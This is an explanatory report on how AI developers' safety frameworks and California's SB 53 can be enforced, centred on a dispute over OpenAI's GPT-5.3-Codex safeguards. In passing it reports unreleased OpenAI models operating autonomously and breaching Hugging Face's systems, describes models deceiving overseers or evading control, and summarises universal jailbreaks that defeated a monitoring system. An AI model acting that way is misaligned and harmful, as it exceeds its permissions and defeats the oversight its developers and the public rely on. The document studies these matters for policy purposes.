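# Legal and reputational accountability for breaking AI safety commitments

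## What have AI companies promised, and who could hold them to it?

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will test its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply if the tests find them. These risks include help with building biological weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, and models that escape their developers' control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have since based statutes on them, so these public pledges can now matter in court.

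### From pledges to frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. The commitments did not specify what test results would stop a release.

Earlier commitments did not link what a model can do to what its developer must then do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced that idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI dates its framework to December 2023 in a report on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit,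 held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The Seoul pledge spread a kind of policy that three companies already had, and METR later counted twelve, including those of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

Companies' safety frameworks later served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe the logic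 as letting companies design their own risk practices while government bodies check what the companies claim about those practices.

One result is that some companies now keep two documents. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It keeps the better-known Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond the law. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking "its safety framework" therefore has to specify which document they mean. The two are not always fully separate, because OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of how the company decides on releases.

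### What the promises consist of

Most frameworks combine thresholds, tests, safeguards and conditions for release. OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity show how the parts fit together.

OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. (Devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal also counts.)

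OpenAI first assesses a model with automated tests, using threshold scores set in advance. If the results leave doubt, it can order "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts or studies by outside laboratories. OpenAI reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score alone does not decide the result. The safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, and limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI says these are illustrations, not a definitive checklist.

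A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

That last condition became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI had already disclosed that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7, OpenAI determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response: a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, an indefinite hold on the largest planned training run, and stricter security for any work involving Astra. OpenAI's *Path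 to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

So the framework had some force, since OpenAI bore real delay and cost while citing it. But some Astra training continued under the new security rules, and whether that fits an instruction to "halt further development" depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no procedure for specifying it. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which many readers would have taken as a promise, though it was not one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, when Astra may already have reached Critical.

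Anthropic separates the two more openly. According to GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that structure in February 2026. The current text contains statements of quite different strength. Anthropic "commits" to a list of governance measures, but describes the safety goals in its published roadmap as "not hard commitments". It also recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone because if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

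### Who decides

A company's decision path consists of the steps it follows and the people involved in deciding whether it may train, use or release a model. The published texts contain less detail on decision paths than on thresholds.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, "or a person designated by them", appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

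Google (2026) reports that a forum called Launch Review approves Google DeepMind's model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. ConductAtlas's outside summary of the safety framework refers only to an "appropriate corporate governance body". The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a new section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes this section as thin and too reliant on internal judgment.

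| Framework | Who decides | Person or office named | Discretion reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026) | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse | One office; the designee is open | Leadership can act without the advisory group, and can adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
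| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in California, OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU | Legal entities; release decisions follow the Preparedness Framework | "Holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on risks that rivals already pose | Two offices, no individual | The officer interprets the policy; roadmap goals can change |
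| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Launch Review forum | A committee | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

A company can name the office that holds a power without disclosing who used that power on a given day. OpenAI has not said who made the August 2026 decision to slow its next model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Weeks earlier, the company had divided its preparedness team's work among senior staff in other teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk.

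### Three things that can be vague

When critics call a framework loosely governed, they may mean that the promise is vague, that it is unclear who makes the decisions, or that the company keeps poor records. These faults can occur separately, and they cause different problems for anyone who wants to hold the company to its word.

OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is vague because it sets no number or required level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* therefore concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". A later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was about how to read a single requirement. Precise wording makes even a small lapse easy to see. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month interval between rounds of testing. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic,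 2026), the company acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late. It had also changed a set of tests where ambiguous wording could have required it to amend the policy first. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. In response, it extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

A company can set exact thresholds without specifying who applies them. The section on the allocation of responsibility in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names only two corporations and one corporate board.

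Records matter because courts, regulators and journalists usually examine a decision long after it was made. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach its advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. But leadership can decide without the group, and the promise does not clearly cover those decisions. OpenAI's document for regulators also requires it to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. Anthropic's written commitments go further. It commits to share full risk reports with at least 200 employees, send them to the board along with internal criticism, document staff complaints about noncompliance, and commission an outside check roughly once a year. That check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

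### Who can impose consequences, and on whom

The law treats a company as a person separate from the people who run it. The directors on its board supervise it, and its officers, such as the chief executive, manage it from day to day. A claim against the company, its directors or its officers does not automatically apply to the others.

Three legal terms recur in such cases. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a defendant to pay the government for breaking a law. It involves no criminal conviction and does not compensate victims. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys can be held in contempt. A settlement is an agreement that ends a dispute before a court rules on it, often with a payment and promises about future conduct but no admission of fault. If a judge enters the settlement as an order, breaking it can also be contempt.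 Such an order can replace a loosely worded pledge with an exact, enforceable one.

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and sues on behalf of the public. California's attorney general can enforce both SB 53 and the state's consumer-protection law, and can ask a court for penalties and injunctions. The defendant is usually the company, though consumer law also allows suits against individuals who took part in the wrongdoing.

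Among federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive and unfair business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Both can bring cases against companies and individuals. The SEC can also ask a court to bar a person from serving as a director or officer of a public company.

Shareholders can sue in two ways. Investors who lost money can sue over misleading statements, and they commonly name both the company and the officers who made the statements. Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit in the company's name, usually against its own directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company.

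People injured by a model can sue for compensation, but they have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused their harm. A company's failure to follow its safety framework may be evidence of carelessness, but it does not by itself prove causation. Such suits mostly target the company rather than its employees, because it is legally responsible for what they do in the course of their work and has more money than they do.

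Customers can leave, employees can resign, and campaigners can protest or assign blame, but the public can't fine anyone. It doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof, and it can choose its targets, including individual chief executives.

A vague promise makes a breach harder to prove against any defendant. Leaving the decision-maker unnamed may do little to protect the company, which is responsible for the decision whichever authorized person made it. But it may do a lot to protect an executive if the plaintiff has to show what that person knew and did. A missing record weakens most claims because it leaves the plaintiff with less evidence. Directors, however, have a duty to see that a system for reporting serious risks exists, so they can be sued for the lack of one.

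## When does a loosely written safety framework count as broken?

Penalizing a company for breaking its safety framework requires showing that it did. The best-documented attempt concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them. The two sides agreed on most of the facts and argued mainly about a few lines in a table.

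### The disputed lines

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating that chief executive Sam Altman announced on X, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. It was the first model to pass the preset score on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In the most realistic test, where a model attacks a simulated network from start to finish, it solved 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor.

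In the framework's table of risks and safeguards, OpenAI lists four safeguards for High cyber capability. One is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging their research. The requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, which much of the press coverage blurred by focusing on the public release.

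The risk column has two entries. The first is that the model could make ordinary cyberattacks cheaper and more numerous. The second is that it could get around OpenAI's own controls, and this entry opens with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column on its own, so it took GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating as enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together. On its reading, the misalignment safeguards respond to the second risk, so they apply only when a High model also has long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI explained this in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that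 readers could take it to require the safeguards for every High cyber model in internal use. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the words, though OpenAI's has some support. OpenAI's reading explains why the autonomy condition is in the table at all, and a second table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating. But the disputed line already has one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and OpenAI could have added another. An appendix also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk. That suggests OpenAI has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, rather than avoid the requirement by assuming it.

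Some outside readers found the text clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side. Gallagher also points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

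### Did the model lack autonomy?

OpenAI's reading helps the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

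The system card contains evidence in both directions. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular gave the model a set of challenges in planning and executing multi-stage attacks, and it solved none.

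OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If it had applied the more cautious standard to both, its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards, since it could hardly rule out autonomy without a robust test.

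Under the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI has little defense left. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be enough for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public learned only that the two sides disagreed.

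The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models, which had reportedly operated on their own for days, broke into Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer point to a lack of autonomy. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The framework's disputed wording was still in force then, six months after the company had called it ambiguous.

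OpenAI's practice has since moved toward what the Midas Project wanted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment. This change doesn't settle what the company was obliged to do in February.

### How a text resists a finding of breach

A company can put off a safeguard indefinitely if the trigger is an ability it has no way to measure. Long-range autonomy was one such trigger, and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity has a similar weakness. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston conceded to Nolan that the Hugging Face breach might not qualify, because the phrase could require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. A model can also reach the threshold through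 a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, regardless of severity, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the attack was new and the target well defended.

OpenAI's framework halts development of a Critical model only "until we have specified" adequate standards. Read literally, this lets OpenAI end the halt by writing a standard, although the framework separately requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls.

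Exact thresholds help, but companies can still dispute which models they apply to. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Even when the trigger is clear, the company usually judges whether its own response is good enough. The GPT-5.3-Codex release shows how much evidence of weak safeguards OpenAI can accept under its "sufficiently minimize" standard. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to answer prohibited requests of many kinds. They found six complete ones that defeated a key part of the monitoring system. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, and it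 succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

OpenAI still concluded that it had sufficiently minimized the risk. It expected that such jailbreaks would be hard to discover and that its other monitoring would catch people who used them. This may have been reasonable, since the tested system was one of several layers of defense. But without a defined acceptable failure rate, it is hard to say what test result would have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise.

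Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework's text does not oblige OpenAI to carry out any such practices. The company can do more than the text requires, as it did when it paused training in August 2026.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. This looks like the broadest escape clause, but its conditions are unusually firm. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders could check some of these conditions. For example, OpenAI would clearly be in breach if it relied on the clause without announcing the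 change.

A less visible provision may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Competitors' behavior can therefore lower the standard in a routine decision, and the section on those decisions doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this happens.

These gaps matter more because OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI relied on its "intended meaning", which outsiders could not check. A court or regulator would not have to accept this, and the test under consumer law is how reasonable consumers would understand a statement. But until a case reaches a court or regulator, the company's interpretation determines whether the model ships.

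### When is a rewrite a breach?

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. A breach is conduct that departs from the text in force at the time. If the company has already changed the text by the proper procedure, the change is lawful and acting on the new version is not a breach, even if the new version promises less than the old one.

SB 53 mainly regulates the process for changing a safety framework. A large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI similarly commits to publishing material changes and the reasons for them in a changelog. But changes don't need state approval, and the law sets no test for whether the justification is good. Because the company has 30 days to publish, it could also act on a weaker version for several weeks before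 anyone outside sees it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's February note clarified the framework or amended it. OpenAI's position is that the note only explained what the framework had always meant, in which case the company changed nothing and had nothing to justify. If the note added a condition, it was an amendment, and OpenAI put it in a report about one product without changing the framework itself. An amendment would also have come too late to excuse any large-scale internal deployment before February 5. The Midas Project told Nolan that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before it released the model.

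A clearer case is Anthropic's decision in the same month to drop the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

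Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic kept going after its policy required a pause. It changed the promise before that point and gave its reasons. It therefore amended the policy rather than breaching it, but the change was still a clear retreat, and it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge to hold back models whose risks stay above a company's thresholds.

SB 53's rule on justifying changes probably did not apply to the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic could therefore weaken its detailed promises without changing the document that the state enforces.

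The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI announced in May 2026, had a similar effect, although OpenAI removed nothing from its older Preparedness Framework. The announcement said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026), but only the new document is its SB 53 framework. Nolan's February article had treated the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding. The new document's middle tier for cyber risk repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word. But it leaves out the list of required safeguards, including the disputed line about misalignment, and promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to "acceptable levels". The Midas Project would find it much harder to make its February complaint under this text.

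A rewrite can weaken a framework in some places and strengthen it in others. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking the risk that models could be dangerously persuasive and gave lower priority to safety drills. But it also began to track models' ability to speed up AI research as a separate risk, and required safeguards reports for dangerous models. OpenAI listed all of these changes in a changelog, so readers could at least see what had been removed.

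### The case for flexibility

Developers have good reason to keep their frameworks easy to change, because they write them for models that do not exist yet. When OpenAI published the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it called the framework a "living document" and said it expected to keep updating it as it learned more. The events of August 2026 partly support this view, because OpenAI had to impose rules that the framework did not contain. It now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training based on rewards). If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

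A rigid framework might have delayed such measures, or tied the company to worse ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought a framework written largely in December 2023 was obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a similar argument about legislation. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best ones.

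These are good arguments for frequent updates, but they do not show that a company should be able to weaken its promises at will. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to establish safeguards now and strengthen them as AI becomes more capable. Companies could apply the same principle to their own frameworks by tightening rules immediately but giving public notice before loosening them. This would preserve most of the flexibility they say they need. It would not answer Kaplan's point about competition, which is a reason to loosen rules even when the company has learned nothing new about the risks.

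### Does punishing broken promises lead to weaker ones?

SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they write, which gives them a reason to write less. Each specific promise adds another way to violate the law, while a vague one adds very little risk. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to give the state a short, general document and keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary one. Otherwise, a company that promised a lot would face far more legal risk than a competitor that promised little.

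Anthropic and OpenAI each have two such documents, and the timing is suggestive. Anthropic published its compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its own less than four months after the Midas Project accused it of violating the law.

There are other explanations, though. OpenAI also uses the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the European Union's code of practice, and it says the Preparedness Framework defines risk differently from the law. The Frontier Governance Framework is less specific about safeguards but covers more subjects, including harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking in its voluntary framework. In this respect, legal requirements seem to have broadened OpenAI's public commitments.

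Companies also weakened their promises when they had little legal reason to. The disputed table, the "sufficiently minimize" standard and the clause about competitors all date from April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, and Karnofsky and Kaplan explained this by citing competition and pressure on the company's own assessments, not lawsuits. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns.

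The size of the penalties is another reason for doubt. Gallagher argues that a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. If so, it should do little to discourage specific promises either. Companies may still worry about larger claims under other laws, or about publicity if they are officially found to have broken their word.

The evidence so far, from only a few companies over about two years, supports a limited version of the argument. Legal liability seems to affect where companies put their detailed promises more than whether they make them. That is still a drawback, because no one can use SB 53 to enforce a promise that a company has kept out of its official framework.

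One solution is to have someone other than the company write the standards, so that the company can't reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an independent board sets the rules under SEC supervision. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which governments choose the outcomes and license private organizations to compete over how to achieve them. These organizations might update their standards faster than a legislature could, which would partly address Ball's concern. None yet exists for AI, so SB 53 still relies on promises that the companies write themselves.

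## What does California's SB 53 punish?

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send the state a required document, makes a false or misleading statement the law prohibits, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to comply with its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists these four acts and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

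Most of the duties these penalties enforce are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which calls a safety framework a "frontier AI framework".

### The four acts

The first punishable act is failing to publish or submit a required document. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and, if it materially changes the framework, the new version with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

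Failing to publish a document is probably the easiest violation to prove. It is much harder to show that a document with little substance breaks the law. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework complies if it describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and security. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That example is extreme, but the wording seems to allow it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 11 analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes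 the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Developers can also black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The public may be unable to check a company against its full framework, although the state could still demand the original.

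The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is narrow, because most of the events that qualify involve actual death, injury or catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

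A state emergency official told legislators in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. No court has ruled on that interpretation. If it is right, this part of the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the breach.

The penalty for the last act, failing to comply with one's own framework, is what turns a company's promises into legal duties. The text does not require the state to show that the company intended to break its framework or that anyone was harmed, and it makes no exception for honest mistakes. The attorney general would have to show what the framework required and that the company did not comply. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how difficult it can be to establish what a framework required when its wording is loose.

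SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but its penalty section does not mention this duty. A company that skipped its review would face a penalty only if it had promised the review in its own framework.

### False and misleading statements

The false-statement clause contains two prohibitions. The first applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models and about how the developer manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

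The penalty section, however, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to publish the shorter transparency report required of it, but it owes no penalty under SB 53. This gap mainly concerns start-ups that have raised enough money to train very large models but do not yet have much revenue. The attorney general might still sue them under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

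Both prohibitions apply wherever a statement appears. A blog post, a system card or an interview could count, and so could a chief executive's post on X if the executive was speaking for the company. The first prohibition therefore reaches further than the duty to comply, because it also covers what a company says about its voluntary policy. If a company breaks a promise in that policy and falsely claims to have kept it, it has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

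A company's promise doesn't become a false statement just because the company later breaks it. The attorney general would also have to show, for example, that the company never meant to keep the promise or that the promise misled people about what the company was already doing.

The subject matter is also limited. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. A false claim about how well a chatbot resists ordinary scams would fall outside the first prohibition.

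The second prohibition may cover more than catastrophic risks, since a company can put other subjects in its framework. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, for example. But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a court might ignore anything else in the document.

A statement must also be "materially" false or misleading, a term that section 22757.12 does not define. In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision, such as whether to buy a product or a share. It is less clear whose decision matters under SB 53, because customers, employees, regulators and people who have never used a model all have reasons to care about catastrophic risk. The word should at least exclude trivial errors. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and if it had wrongly claimed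 to be on time, the attorney general would have had trouble showing that the error was material. It would be much easier to show that a claim to have run tests that never took place was material.

"Misleading" extends the clause to statements that are literally true. A company could mislead readers by publishing the tests its safeguards passed and leaving out the ones they failed.

### The good-faith exception

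The clause exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the situation at the time. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that nobody has checked may be acting in good faith but not reasonably, while one who makes a defensible claim but believes it is false is not acting in good faith.

The exception is sensible because developers have to describe risks that nobody can measure well, and some of their judgments will be wrong. If each mistake could lead to a penalty, companies would have a strong reason to publish as little as possible. But the exception also helps companies with ambiguous frameworks, because the more reasonable readings a framework has, the easier it is for a company to defend its claim to have followed it.

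In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, if a court accepted the Midas Project's interpretation of the disputed safeguards and treated the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's official framework at the time, OpenAI's claim to have complied with SB 53 would have been false. The company would still have a respectable defense to the charge of making a false statement. It could argue that its own reading was sincere, and that the ambiguous wording made that reading reasonable.

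Good faith would not be a defense to the charge of failing to comply, because the exception covers only statements. A judge might treat the violation as less severe and reduce the penalty if OpenAI was sincere, but it would still be a violation. Vague wording can therefore help a company both by making a breach harder to establish and by making a mistaken denial easier to excuse.

Section 22757.12 has no rule on who must prove good faith, which makes a company's records more important. A company's good faith depends on what the people who approved a statement knew. If the company must prove that it qualifies for the good-faith exception, it will struggle without a record of who approved the statement or why, but if the attorney general must disprove good faith, the missing records help the company.

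### Must a framework name a decision-maker?

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of its safety processes. Neither provision mentions a named person, a job title or a committee.

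SB 53 requires frameworks to describe internal governance practices, which is looser than the requirement to "specify internal governance structures" that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* attributes to it. A company can describe a practice such as an internal audit or a record-keeping rule without revealing who approves a release.

A framework that omitted governance would clearly fall short, and one that assigned decisions to a particular office would almost certainly be enough. It is harder to judge a framework that promises review by "appropriate" people or bodies. The attorney general could argue that practices cannot "ensure implementation" if nobody is responsible for them, and that a description of a review is incomplete unless it identifies the reviewer. The company could reply that it only has to describe its approach, and that the Legislature would have asked for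 names if it had wanted them.

The company probably has the better argument, because legislators considered a more demanding version and dropped it. The committee's analysis of July 16, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version that covered individual release decisions. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish why it was releasing the model and how it reached that decision. The final law omits this requirement and adds the general item on governance practices.

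OpenAI's legal framework, which assigns responsibility to two corporations and a corporate board, would therefore probably satisfy this part of the law. California could still raise the standard. In their November 2026 report, Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

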